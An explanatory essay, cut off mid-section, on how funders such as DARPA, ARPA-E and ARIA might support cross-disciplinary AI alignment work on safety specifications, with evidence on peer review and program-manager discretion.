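# Program Managers, Focused Research Organizations and Convergence Grants: Funding Alignment Problems Between Disciplines

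## Why problems between disciplines are hard to fund

AI alignment means making AI systems pursue what people intend and would endorse. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) divides it into the normative problem of specifying how a system should act and the technical problem of making it comply. Some alignment problems need several disciplines or teams, none of which treats the problem as its own. These cross-cutting problems fit badly into ordinary research funding, in which specialists score proposals from their own field. Funders have tried other arrangements for similar gaps in defence, energy and biology. Some give one expert a budget and wide authority over a program. Others build a temporary organization around a single technical goal, or offer grants that require several disciplines to work together.

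### The specification problem

An AI system that runs part of an electricity grid might be able to cut or restore power without asking a human operator. Before anyone allows this, somebody has to specify which actions are acceptable, and somebody has to show that the system will take only those.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines the second task precisely, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification, also mathematical, describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Proving mathematically that a system satisfies a written specification, with a computer checking the proof, is called formal verification. The paper adds that the specification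 should encode society's criteria for risk, and that these "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". How to deliberate and how to turn the outcome into one specification are questions for other fields.

One of those fields is social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a society should consent to when each person reports how much they value each option and whether they find it acceptable. Their examples include operators of autonomous energy grids. They give three reasons for ruling an option out: too few people accept it, it disproportionately burdens a minority, or a clearly better option exists. A simple approval threshold addresses the first reason but not the second, because it cannot distinguish scattered,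 mild objections from a cohesive group's shared objection. Their rule for minorities lets a group of *s* people out of *n* block an option if no member accepts it and all members agree that more than a share 1 − *s*/*n* of the options are better.

Suppose 100 residents must judge 20 ways of rationing power on a winter evening, and 20 of them depend on electric medical equipment. Those 20 could veto a plan if they all agreed that at least 17 of the other plans were better, however the other 80 residents voted.

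Developers commonly train language models on human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs, and a reward model learns to predict which output they prefer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that when these people disagree, the standard method ranks outputs exactly as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, would, given unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the form of the reward. An output's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. The rule favours outputs that most people find tolerable over outputs with both strong supporters and strong opponents. That may or may not suit a power grid, but developers who treat disagreement as statistical noise adopt the rule without openly choosing it.

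Law is relevant because societies have already settled many questions about acceptable conduct through legitimate institutions, but applying those answers is not simple. Kolt and colleagues list several jurisdictions whose law a system might follow, including those where it operates, where its servers are located, where its developer is based and where affected people live. They also leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide.

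Someone must then translate the result into a formal language, and a word such as "harm" has disputed edge cases. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable proxy for harm may match people's judgments in normal conditions but diverge from them once a capable system optimizes against it. Machine-learning researchers can try to learn the specification from data, but even unlimited data from most sources would not uniquely identify a person's underlying preferences. Connecting these tasks raises further open problems. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes how stakeholders might vote on which metrics a system must satisfy, or use medians to set the thresholds. Choosing metrics and thresholds together, with guarantees of fairness, remains unsolved.

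A single grant proposal covering all this would probably look marginal to every specialist. A social choice theorist looks for new theorems, but much of the budget would pay for software. A verification researcher normally starts from a specification someone else has written. Machine-learning reviewers expect a method that improves performance on a known task, and a legal scholar might see little legal argument in a project whose output is code.

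Those are conjectures about reviewers, but the literature is consistent with them. Computational social choice has had its own workshop every two years since 2006, and many of its researchers consider themselves part of the AI community. Even so, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) reports that little work had connected the field to the alignment of modern AI. Kolt and colleagues make the same complaint about law. The gap has since narrowed, partly because a funder asked for the work. In October 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) issued a call, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offering economic, social, legal and political scientists £3.4 million from a £59 million programme to study such questions. ARIA later funded six teams, according to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. One of the teams includes several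 co-authors of Dong and colleagues' paper.

### How a grant panel decides

Most public funding agencies rely on peer review, choosing proposals by the scores of outside experts, usually from the applicant's own discipline. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, trace the American form of peer review to the Office of Naval Research in the 1940s. When a grants manager there received a proposal at the edge of his competence, he would mail a copy to a colleague and follow up by telephone. Political pressure later moved much of the decision from agency staff to the reviewers.

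*Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) describes how the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of life science research, chooses which grant applications to fund. The NIH sends each application to a panel of about twenty reviewers according to its scientific focus. Two to five of them, chosen for relevant expertise, read it closely, write critiques and give preliminary scores from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). The panel then discusses the application, and its members give overall scores. The NIH averages these, multiplies by ten, ranks the applications and funds them in order until the money runs out. It departs from the ranking about 5% of the time.

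Averaging reviewers' scores hides disagreement. On a three-member panel where 1 is the best score, a proposal scored 3, 3 and 3 would beat one scored 1, 1 and 8, even though two of the three reviewers thought the second exceptional. A proposal on the specification problem could easily get scores like 1, 1 and 8 if reviewers from two fields were enthusiastic and a reviewer from another was indifferent.

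Carson and colleagues tested whether scientists want this rule. They showed experienced biomedical researchers real project abstracts with randomly generated reviewer scores and asked them to rank the projects for funding. The researchers would accept an average score 0.1 points worse in exchange for one more unit of variance, and those closest to a project's subject favored disagreement most. Applying the preferences of these closer experts would reverse about one funding decision in ten. The experiment measured scientists' preferences, so it cannot show that divisive projects produce better research.

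Incentives, as well as panels, make these problems hard to fund. Wu (2023), in *Focused Research Organizations*, argues that academic incentives work against medium-sized and large teams that cross disciplines, and against projects with little chance of publishable results. Companies have little reason to build tools that everyone can use for free. Academics and companies therefore both have little incentive to build open software for writing and checking specifications. Such software could be useful to every developer of safety-critical AI but give a young researcher few papers to show an appointments committee.

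### Evidence on mixed and novel proposals

The largest measurement comes from Australia. In *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016) analysed all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme between 2010 and 2014. Applicants must label their project with at least one of 1,238 field codes and give each code a percentage. Bromham and colleagues arranged the codes in a tree, as evolutionary biologists arrange species, and used a biodiversity measure to calculate how distant and how evenly balanced a proposal's fields were. Scores run from 0 for a single field to 1 for the most distant fields in equal shares. An even mix of biology and art therefore scores higher than an even mix of biochemistry and genetics.

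Proposals' success rate fell as the measure of how much they mixed fields rose. The slope was −0.40 in log-odds, and the fitted success rate fell from about 20.5% at zero to 14.7% at one, a relative fall of more than a quarter. The pattern held in nearly all research fields and after adjusting for the year, the primary field, the number of codes and the type of university. Proposals with more investigators did slightly better, so in this scheme the lower success rate was linked to the mixture of fields and not the size of the team.

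Bammer, in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, suggests that reviewers from single disciplines may be ill-equipped to judge how a project plans to integrate its fields. Bromham and colleagues also consider this explanation, but their study does not establish the cause. They had no independent measure of quality, and they acknowledge that interdisciplinary proposals may differ in quality from narrower ones.

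*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) examines reviewers' behaviour more directly, through an experiment at an American medical school. The team collected 150 short proposals for research on endocrine disease and recruited 142 accomplished researchers from inside and outside that speciality to review them. Each reviewer was randomly assigned 15 proposals, giving 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs, and scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10. The identities of authors and reviewers were hidden. The team measured each proposal's novelty by taking its standard subject keywords and calculating what fraction of the keyword pairs had never appeared together in PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers.

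Moving from the least to the most novel proposal lowered the expected score by 2.67 points. The most novel fifth of proposals drove the result; at low levels, extra novelty raised scores. The estimate needs some caution because it rests on 689 pairs for which the team had full information about the applicants, and it depends on statistical adjustment for topic, track record and presentation. Without any of those adjustments, it shrinks to −0.25, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Boudreau and colleagues also could not rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average.

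Their finding about expertise is firmer because random assignment supports a causal interpretation. Reviewers whose work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than the most distant reviewers did, probably because experts notice more flaws. The unusual combination of subjects in a proposal on AI specifications would count against it, but reviewers might be lenient about the parts they know least. The Australian figures suggest that this leniency does not fully offset the penalty, though they come from a different country and type of panel.

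### What peer review does well

Peer review helps predict how productive funded research will be. Across more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, even after adjustment for field and the applicant's record and institution. Goldstein and Kearney, who review this literature, also report that a later analysis of the same data found scores informative only at the top of the range. Neither result covers rejected applications, where neglected work between disciplines would be.

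Defenders of peer review also value its resistance to corruption and political influence. A panel spreads power among people who do not control the budget, and applicants can check the decision against written critiques. An arrangement that gives one person more discretion needs another safeguard against favouritism and error.

### Three alternatives

Four questions help compare the alternatives: who chooses the problem, who chooses the people, who can stop the work and who owns the result. Under an ordinary grant, applicants choose the problem and the team, a panel chooses among the proposals, the project usually runs its full term, and the researchers publish what they find.

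A program manager is an expert whom an agency hires for a few years to design a research program, choose its teams and steer them. The title is "program director" at ARPA-E, the US Energy Department's research agency, and "Programme Director" at ARIA. Program managers get their authority from the ARPA model, a set of practices that began at the US defence agency DARPA. The manager chooses the problem and often divides it into technical areas, each with its own teams and call for proposals. Outside experts may advise on selection, but the manager need not follow their scores, and ARPA-E program directors have tended to back proposals that divided reviewers. The manager can end a project that fails a go/no-go milestone, a test set in advance to decide whether work continues. In its call on specifications, ARIA likewise required applicants to agree success criteria before starting, with termination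 as one possible outcome. Ownership depends on the contract; that call required open-access results and open-source software. The program still needs a transition, the handover of its results to someone who will use and maintain them.

A focused research organization (FRO) is a non-profit with a full-time team, a fixed budget and a limited life, set up to produce one tool, dataset or system as a public good. Its founders usually propose the problem, and a funder decides whether to back it. The FRO then hires staff directly, as a start-up would, so mathematicians, lawyers and software engineers could work for one employer on one product. The work ends by default when the FRO's planned life is over, and the funder can withhold further money. Outsiders should be able to use the output freely because it is a public good, but someone else must maintain it after the FRO closes.

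Convergence research starts from a specific problem and combines methods from several disciplines to solve it. The US National Science Foundation funds it through grants that stay closer to the ordinary funding system than the other two models do. The funder typically sets a theme, applicants define a problem within it and assemble the team, and reviewers help choose among applications. The funder can decline to support a team beyond its current grant, while the researchers and their institutions generally keep the results, subject to the grant's terms. For the specification problem, such a grant would give social choice theorists and verification researchers a reason to apply together. They would still have to decide who directs the work and, like other mixed teams, spend time developing a shared language.

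## DARPA and the program manager

The US government created the Advanced Research Projects Agency in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, to prevent further technological surprises. The agency added "Defense" to its name in 1972, becoming DARPA. It has no laboratories of its own and pays universities, companies and other organizations to do its research. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) puts its budget at about $3 billion a year and the number of its program managers at roughly 100. Each manager therefore directs, on average, about $30 million of research a year.

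### The life of a program

DARPA hires program managers from universities, companies and the armed forces, usually for three to five years. Because it hires outside the civil service rules, it can recruit quickly and pay more than most agencies. Joshua Elliott, a manager there from 2017 to 2023, describes the hiring process in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*. The main part of the job interview is a practice pitch for a program. Elliott, a physicist who had never taken a computer science class, ran programs in AI. By his account, DARPA wanted people with ambitious ideas, drive and an ability to communicate, and thought little about management experience. He estimates that nine out of ten managers change or drop the idea they arrived with.

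New managers often spend a year or more exploring their subject. Piore, Colatat and Reynolds interviewed MIT researchers and agency officials for a chapter in *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies* (Bonvillian, Van Atta and Windham, 2019). They describe managers reading, making visits, and holding small meetings and conferences where specialists debate possible approaches. Military liaison officers explain what the armed services need. At ARPA-E this stage can take up to 18 months of a three-year contract, so most program directors there create only one program.

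The manager then pitches the program to an office director and the director of the agency, the only two layers of management above a program manager. George Heilmeier, who led DARPA from 1975 to 1977, required anyone proposing a program to answer six questions, still famous as the "Heilmeier Catechism". They covered the limits of current practice, the state of the technology, what was new, how to measure success, what the milestones were and how he would know the work was progressing.

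If the leadership agrees, the manager publishes a call for proposals, usually divided into technical areas. One of Elliott's programs sought AI that could understand a small human team well enough to coach it. The first technical area covered building AI agents, and the second covered cognitive, psychological and social science. For the third, Elliott wanted a single team to build a test environment in a video game, connect everyone's components and run the experiments.

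Calls for proposals often include numerical targets. In 2010 ARPA-E asked for ways to store electricity at a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, a figure that later became an industry benchmark. A 2007 DARPA program on using light to send data through computer chips gave teams nine months to demonstrate working devices. Teams that passed entered a two-year phase with measurable milestones every six months. Piore and colleagues found that DARPA typically sets its targets unrealistically high to focus debate about what the technology could do.

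The manager chooses the expert reviewers and, according to Piore and colleagues, makes the final decision alone. Elliott, however, says office leaders approve the manager's choices at a meeting. DARPA's guide to such calls (2024) includes a sample evaluation form with space for the manager's recommendation. Managers often back rival approaches to the same problem. One funded six teams because nobody could tell which technology would succeed. Goldstein and Kearney's evidence on how well such choices turn out comes from ARPA-E.

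Successful teams sign contracts with specific deliverables and report every quarter. Elliott's teams also had working-group calls five times a week, full-day visits, and meetings every six months that sometimes drew 200 people. Consulting firms with long ties to DARPA train new managers and help run the programs. Piore and colleagues point out that these contractors provide much of the agency's continuity, because its own employees leave so soon.

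Besides ending projects that miss their milestones, a manager can revise or cancel work that new developments have made obsolete. Elliott had spent $10 million to $12 million over four years on software for extracting causal claims from text when large language models arrived. He replaced the software with a fine-tuned model, which worked as well or better on the first attempt. Work in any multi-year program on AI alignment could become obsolete in the same way.

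To make a transition more likely, Tony Tether, DARPA's director from 2001 to 2009, often required managers to get a "budget wedge" before they started. This was a formal promise from an armed service to keep funding a project that reached its benchmarks. Elliott thinks transition takes a different skill from launching a program because it involves patiently persuading a large bureaucracy.

### Four elements that may need each other

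Azoulay and colleagues reduce the ARPA model to four elements:

- Organizational flexibility: the agency has few layers, independence from the rest of its department, fixed-term staff and freedom to write unusual contracts.
- Bottom-up program design: managers identify the gaps worth filling.
- Discretion in project selection: managers can overrule reviewers.
- Active project management: managers change budgets, tasks and milestones as results arrive.

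They propose that the elements work best as a bundle, because adopting one makes the others more valuable. Managers who choose disputed proposals take on more risk, which they can limit only if they can also stop weak projects early. Close control of researchers also has a drawback, since Howard Hughes Medical Institute scientists, who can choose and change their research directions, publish more high-impact papers than similar scientists whose NIH grants fix the aims in advance. The ARPA model moves some of that freedom from researchers to the manager, who explores by designing the program and choosing among approaches. People who can do this are also likely to expect authority over the rest of the job.

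This is a hypothesis, and Azoulay and colleagues, who all took part in a National Academies review of ARPA-E, acknowledge that nobody had tested how the elements interact. DARPA's history counts against a strict version of the claim. *A Note on the Changing Faces of (D)ARPA* (Gilliam, 2025) shows that office directors, more than individual managers, set the direction of DARPA's computing office in its early decades. The office also gave universities large grants with few conditions. It had plenty of flexibility and discretion, but much less bottom-up design and active management than the bundle implies.

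A funder might also get some of the benefits without DARPA-style program managers. One MIT professor who had served on National Science Foundation panels told Piore and colleagues that the panels could pick out high-risk, original research if the foundation instructed them to. That is one person's opinion, but testing it would cost a funder little.

Giving managers this much power weakens accountability. Managers leave after a few years, often before anyone can judge the results, and a failed program may not hurt their next career move. Researchers must also trust them with unpublished ideas. Some academics complained that after they described an idea to a DARPA manager, the agency funded a large contractor to carry it out. Erica Fuchs, who reported these complaints, could not verify them.

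### Connecting researchers who do not normally talk

Fuchs gives the most detailed available account of how managers use their authority. For a 2010 study reprinted in *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies*, she interviewed fifty managers, engineers and professors involved in four semiconductor technologies DARPA had supported. One manager described his job as bringing together communities "that don't naturally talk".

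One example is DARPA's funding of research on silicon-germanium, an alloy that later entered mainstream chip production. In the 1990s the founder of a start-up told a DARPA manager about the material's potential. A professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, then showed the manager a graph of how its electrical properties changed with its composition. The graph had two data points, and the manager asked for a third. The professor faxed it the next day and received a small grant. The manager also called a researcher at IBM, who turned out to be studying the same effect, and gave him about $2 million.

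Fuchs suggests that the manager may have been the only person who knew what all three were doing. Leading scientists tend to guard their early results, but DARPA required the people it funded to present their work to one another at workshops. The start-up's founder and the IBM researcher never published or patented anything together, so a search of publications would have missed the connection. DARPA's support also served as an endorsement that helped persuade IBM to spend its own money. A professor told Fuchs that the National Science Foundation was more willing to fund an idea once DARPA had backed it.

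Under Tether, managers used much the same methods with different people. They encouraged established companies to form teams with universities and start-ups, and competitors began using the workshops to coordinate their plans. One professor complained that the companies were all presenting the same thing. An industry engineer thought this coordination was essential because no company could introduce a new technology without its suppliers and rivals.

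Two of Fuchs's four technologies had already reached production when she studied them, so her cases cannot show how often this kind of matchmaking fails. Colatat (2015), in *An organizational perspective to funding science*, compared DARPA with other funders by using MIT invention disclosures to match DARPA-funded collaborations with similar ones. The DARPA-funded research was at least 6.0 percentage points more likely to involve novel collaborations. Matching cannot fully rule out the possibility that DARPA attracts researchers who are already willing to work with new people, and new collaborations are not necessarily productive. Still, this is the best evidence that DARPA's methods help with the first obstacle to solving a cross-cutting problem, which is getting the right people to work together.

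### ARPANET

The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, is the standard example of a manager assembling a team. Azoulay and colleagues credit Robert Taylor with awarding the contract to a group that included Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), an engineering company, instead of the large defence contractor Raytheon. Taylor thought the group was a better "cultural fit". Gilliam gives more of the credit to Larry Roberts, who pursued the project and led DARPA's computing office. Either way, someone with technical knowledge and a budget made a judgment that would have been hard to express as a score.

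Frank Heart, BBN's project leader, recalled that the company had equipment installed and running nine months after the contract award. A colleague, Alexander McKenzie, remembered that BBN could choose a computer because it was good enough, without bidding that would have added three months. DARPA also paid for researchers from different institutions to meet to work out the network's early protocols. Heart and McKenzie gave these accounts in 1990. Both had been contractors on a famous success and disliked the procurement rules that came later.

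The ARPANET also depended on large block grants that DARPA had earlier given to computing departments at universities such as MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. The departments could spend part of the money as they wished, and they supplied many of the people the network needed. Researchers at universities without such grants complained that DARPA had unfairly overlooked them. Roberts had general uses in mind more than a specific military requirement, and expected better communication to help the armed forces somehow.

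### Strategic Computing

In 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year effort to create machine intelligence. Historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, who had rare access to the agency's archives, wrote the initiative's history in *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computing research and made real technical advances, but did not achieve machine intelligence.

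Robert Kahn, who led the computing office, thought computers would have to be about a thousand times more powerful to support serious AI applications. His office funded better chips, new software and parallel computers, which split a task among many processors. DARPA tied this research to three military applications: an assistant for pilots, a system for managing naval battles and a self-driving vehicle.

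The Autonomous Land Vehicle needed both computer-vision research and practical engineering. DARPA hired the defence company Martin Marietta to build the vehicle and university researchers to supply much of the vision software. Gilliam, drawing on Roland and Shiman, describes how the two groups' priorities diverged. Martin Marietta pressed DARPA for precise intermediate benchmarks, then met them with as little new technology as possible. Many of the university researchers cared more about interesting algorithms than about the vehicle, and their software often failed when engineers installed it on a real machine.

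The benchmarks were a proxy for what DARPA wanted, and they stopped working as one once the contractor aimed at them. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of the same failure in specifications for AI systems. Alignment programs that use numerical milestones could therefore create in their contracts the same problem they are trying to solve in AI.

New procurement laws made the vehicle's problems harder to fix. Earlier managers had talked informally with researchers and agreed who would do what before anyone wrote a contract. After the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, DARPA had to open many more contracts to competition, and related rules limited contact between its staff and possible bidders. Ronald Ohlander, who managed the AI work, could bring researchers together to help plan the project but could not discuss their individual roles. He could not be sure the winners would cooperate, so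 he put a requirement to share information in their contracts.

Managers disagreed about how much harm the rules did. Paul Losleben said he accomplished less with twice the budget because he could no longer work closely with researchers. Ohlander's budget rose from $14 million to $55 million, and he thought the extra money was worth the paperwork. Gilliam acknowledges that the vehicle might have failed under the old rules too. The Army had shown little interest in it, and universities were moving away from applied contracts while companies were cutting back on ambitious research. The manager of the pilot's assistant believed that a different problem, pressure for an early prototype, had forced the team to build a less advanced system than it could have.

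Ohlander had divided the vision program into two phases, which limited the damage. DARPA dropped Martin Marietta after the first phase and shifted the vehicle work towards Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, which valued both new research and working machines. Putting the two kinds of expertise in one institution worked better than requiring separate organizations to cooperate, and focused research organizations are based on the same idea.

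### HACMS and assurance for AI

High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which began in 2012, is more directly relevant to the specification problem. Security researchers had recently shown that they could take over a car's controls remotely. Kathleen Fisher, a specialist in programming languages, designed HACMS to find out whether formal verification could prevent such attacks. The program brought together verification researchers, operating-system developers, control engineers and vehicle manufacturers. One technical area was for a red team, security experts whose job was to break into the vehicles.

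Much of the work relied on seL4, a small operating-system kernel developed in Australia. Its developers had proved that its code matched a mathematical specification. The kernel isolates programs from one another, so an attacker who takes over the camera software, for example, cannot use it to reach the flight controls. Other teams wrote flight software in new programming languages that rule out several common kinds of error.

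At the start of the program, the red team could take control of an ordinary quadcopter. About 18 months later, it attacked a rebuilt version and failed, despite having six weeks and access to the source code. In 2015, it tested Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter. The team began with control of one part of the onboard computer system but could not break out of that part or disrupt the helicopter's operation.

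These tests give the proofs limited support, because a red team can report only on the attacks it tries and a proof covers only the properties in the specification. Neither would rule out a false GPS signal or an unwise instruction from the operator. The specifications also dealt with conventional software, and engineers can define its correct behaviour far more easily than that of a large neural network. Even so, ARIA later used HACMS as a precedent for Safeguarded AI.

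Work on the program's methods continued after it ended. The owners of seL4 released the kernel as open-source software in 2014, and a foundation now maintains it. DARPA also funded a successor program, Cyber Assured Systems Engineering, to turn the methods into tools for ordinary engineering teams.

DARPA's programs on AI itself have had less clear-cut results. Explainable AI, which ran from 2017 to 2021, combined machine learning with psychological research on what makes an explanation useful. It produced an open-source toolkit but no single method that worked for every user and task. Assured Autonomy, which has also ended, developed tools for verifying and monitoring vehicles with learned components. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a more recent DARPA solicitation, requests tools that a red team could use to test AI-enabled military systems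 on the ground and in the air. SABER is meant to find weaknesses, whereas HACMS tried to prove that certain weaknesses were absent.

### How reliable is the reputation?

Lists of DARPA's achievements usually include the internet, GPS and stealth aircraft. These lists suffer from survivorship bias because people compile them after learning which projects succeeded. The most extensive evaluation that Piore and colleagues could find, a three-volume study by Richard Van Atta and others, covers about forty projects. It omits projects that DARPA rejected, abandoned or folded into something else. It cannot show how often DARPA's approach works, or whether another agency would have done better with the same money.

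DARPA made a fairer test harder by refusing to give Piore and colleagues the data they needed to compile a full list of projects. It said it should be judged by its contribution to the military's mission. The researchers used MIT's records for 1997 to 2008 instead.

| Funder of MIT research | Average award | Awards leading to a patent | Funding per patent | Funding per start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
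| DARPA | $2.1 million | 12.9% | $7.1 million | $54.5 million |
| National Science Foundation | $0.6 million | 3.0% | $6.5 million | $83.6 million |
| NIH | $1.5 million | 3.1% | $21.9 million | $282.5 million |

Piore and colleagues conclude that DARPA did better than the other agencies on every measure. Their figures support that for start-ups, but much of DARPA's lead in patents per award comes from the larger size of its awards. National Science Foundation awards produced slightly more patents per dollar. The agencies also fund different subjects, and patents are a poor measure of basic research.

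Failure is also hard to define. Elliott says very few DARPA programs fail completely, because even those that miss their goals usually advance a field. By that standard, Strategic Computing was not a failure either, and hardly any result would count against the agency. Russell (2023) is more cautious in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure*. After 11 years at ARPA agencies, he thinks there are too few such agencies, and too little data, to know which of their features matter.

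DARPA has also changed greatly over time, and its successes did not all come from one model. Jack Ruina, director in the early 1960s, gave managers wide autonomy and supported basic research with no immediate military use. Heilmeier demanded concrete deliverables and mocked the agency he inherited as "NSF West". His successor relaxed the demands and restored money for basic computing research. In the 1990s managers again had considerable freedom. Tether then tied funding to go/no-go reviews, typically every six to nine months, and barred universities and start-ups from leading many projects. The share of DARPA's money going to university researchers fell by nearly half.

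Go/no-go milestones, now a common feature of ARPA-style programs, therefore come more from Heilmeier and Tether than from the period that produced the ARPANET, so an agency that copies them cannot cite the ARPANET as evidence that they work. Ambitious work was still possible under strict management. During Tether's tenure, the program manager Geoff Ling ran a program that made major advances in prosthetic arms controlled through the nervous system.

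Other US departments have copied DARPA with mixed results. The Department of Homeland Security got its own version, HSARPA, in 2002. Bonvillian writes in *DARPA and its ARPA-E and IARPA clones* that the department did not set it up adequately, and that many of its early staff, including recruits from DARPA, left in frustration. Elliott reports that people involved blamed the lack of a clear mission. The department later tried to re-establish the agency.

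Bonvillian is much more positive about ARPA-E and IARPA, the intelligence agencies' version of DARPA, and considers the model proven. In the same year, Azoulay and colleagues observed that ARPA-E had not yet produced a success on the scale of DARPA's most famous ones. ARPA-E was then less than ten years old, and technologies such as new batteries can take decades to affect a market.

### The case against more ARPAs

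In *No, We Don't Need Another ARPA*, Paschkewitz and Patt (2023) draw on their experience as former DARPA program managers to argue that new ARPAs address the wrong problem. They think the United States has enough organizations for inventing things but lacks diffusion capacity, the ability to spread inventions and put them to use. They cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose research shows that the late nineteenth-century United States struggled to match Europe's inventions but grew rapidly because it was better at adopting them.

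Paschkewitz and Patt see gaps at every stage between research and use. Academics mostly read work from their own subfields, and university funding rewards citations more than practical results. Venture capitalists want high returns within five to ten years, which suits software better than hardware. The corporate laboratories that once brought together new technology, business needs and engineers have largely disappeared. Another agency that funds early research would leave these gaps open. This criticism also applies to focused research organizations, which Paschkewitz and Patt count among the many new ARPA-style bodies.

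One of Paschkewitz and Patt's preferred models is the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a US agency that studied aircraft design in the 1920s and 1930s. It published its findings as blueprints, data tables and calculations that company engineers could use directly. Paschkewitz and Patt also recommend paying academics to spend a year in industry, building technology from modular parts, and having the government promise to buy a product before it exists.

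The head of Speculative Technologies, a private research organization on the ARPA model, replied in Issues in Science and Technology's *A Focus on Diffusion Capacity*. He pointed out that DARPA had helped to lead SEMATECH, a consortium of semiconductor companies that Paschkewitz and Patt praise. He argued that new agencies can adapt the model, as ARPA-E did by hiring advisers on bringing technology to market, and that nothing prevents program managers from using their freedom to work on manufacturing and partnerships. He conceded that legislators' scrutiny and contracting rules now restrict government ARPAs, and suggested private ones as an alternative, though he has an interest in that conclusion because he runs one.

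Elliott's defence is more political: he would accept an ARPA if Congress will fund one but won't fund a larger ordinary research budget. That may be a good reason to create an agency, but it is not evidence that the agency would outperform other ways of spending the money.

The reply shows that ARPAs can help with diffusion, but not that they usually do. ARPA-E's market advisers are a weak example, because the National Academies review recommended that the agency rethink that program. DARPA at least has the armed forces as a potential customer. But a program to build tools for writing and checking AI specifications would need AI developers, regulators or operators of critical systems to adopt them, and a program manager has no authority over these groups.

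## ARPA-E: how well program managers choose projects

A program manager who overrules expert reviewers may have noticed something they missed, or may be wrong. To find out which, an agency would have to collect reviewers' scores, let its managers ignore them and record the results. The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E) comes close to doing this. Congress authorized it in 2007, after the National Academies recommended an energy agency modelled on DARPA, and first funded it in 2009.

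The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) reports that ARPA-E has about 15 program directors and a budget of roughly $280 million a year, a tenth of DARPA's. Applicants first send a short concept paper, and the agency encourages about one in five to write a full proposal. Outside experts score each proposal's impact, technical merit, team and management plan from 1 to 5, where 5 is best. Applicants can reply to the reviewers' comments. The program director then recommends which proposals to fund, and the agency's director nearly always agrees. About 5% of applicants reach award negotiations.

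### Three ways to rank the same proposals

Suppose a program director receives three proposals for better batteries, and three reviewers score each one.

| Proposal | Reviewers' scores | Mean | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: improved lithium battery | 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 3 |
| B: new electrode material | 4, 4, 2 | 3.3 | 2 | 4 |
| C: battery without lithium | 5, 2, 1 | 2.7 | 1 | 5 |

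If there is money for only one project, ranking by mean score selects B. Ranking by minimum score favours proposals without detractors and selects A. Ranking by maximum score favours proposals with a champion (a reviewer who rates them highly) and selects C. If there is money for two projects, the mean and minimum rules both select A and B, while the maximum rule selects B and C.

Ranking proposals by their mean score also limits how much reviewers can disagree about the ones selected. If three reviewers give a proposal an average of 4.7, none of them can have scored it below 4, whereas a proposal with a maximum score of 5 can have any scores from the other reviewers.

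### How often directors overruled the scores

Goldstein and Kearney obtained the scores of 1,216 full proposals submitted to 33 ARPA-E programs between 2009 and 2015. They left out the agency's open calls, which accept ideas from any area of energy technology, because several directors shared those decisions. Each proposal had three reviews on average, and ARPA-E selected 31% of the proposals.

To compare the directors with a conventional panel, Goldstein and Kearney imagined an agency that funded the same number of proposals in each program as the director had, but always chose those with the highest mean scores. They called a project "promoted" if the director funded it even though its score fell below the imagined agency's cutoff. They repeated the comparison using minimum and maximum scores. In the battery example, a director with money for one project who chose C would have promoted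 it by the mean and the minimum, but not by the maximum.

The sample was 165 projects, worth $393 million, that had ended by December 2015. By this definition, directors had promoted 55% of them based on mean score, 52% based on minimum score and 47% based on maximum score. About 28% of the projects fell below all three cutoffs, and 27% were above all three.

If directors had followed the ranking exactly, none of the projects they selected would have been promoted; if they had ignored the scores, about 69% would have been, the same as the share of all proposals that ARPA-E rejected. By this measure, directors were closer to ignoring the scores than to following them. Scores still had some influence, or at least reflected qualities that directors also valued. Each additional point of mean score was associated with a 19-percentage-point increase in the chance of selection, compared with 47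 under a strict ranking.

Program directors differed widely in how much they departed from reviewers' scores. In the National Academies' related analysis, the share of low-scoring projects ranged from about 30% in one program to 91% in another.

### The BEEST battery program

Batteries for Electrical Energy Storage in Transportation (BEEST), which ARPA-E launched in 2010, was one of these competitions. It sought electric vehicle batteries that cost $250 per kilowatt-hour or less, when a typical lithium-ion system cost $800 to $1,200. ARPA-E selected nine of 74 full proposals, although a note in the same paper gives the number of funded teams as ten. The selected proposals' scores spanned the full range, and many were below the ninth-highest score.

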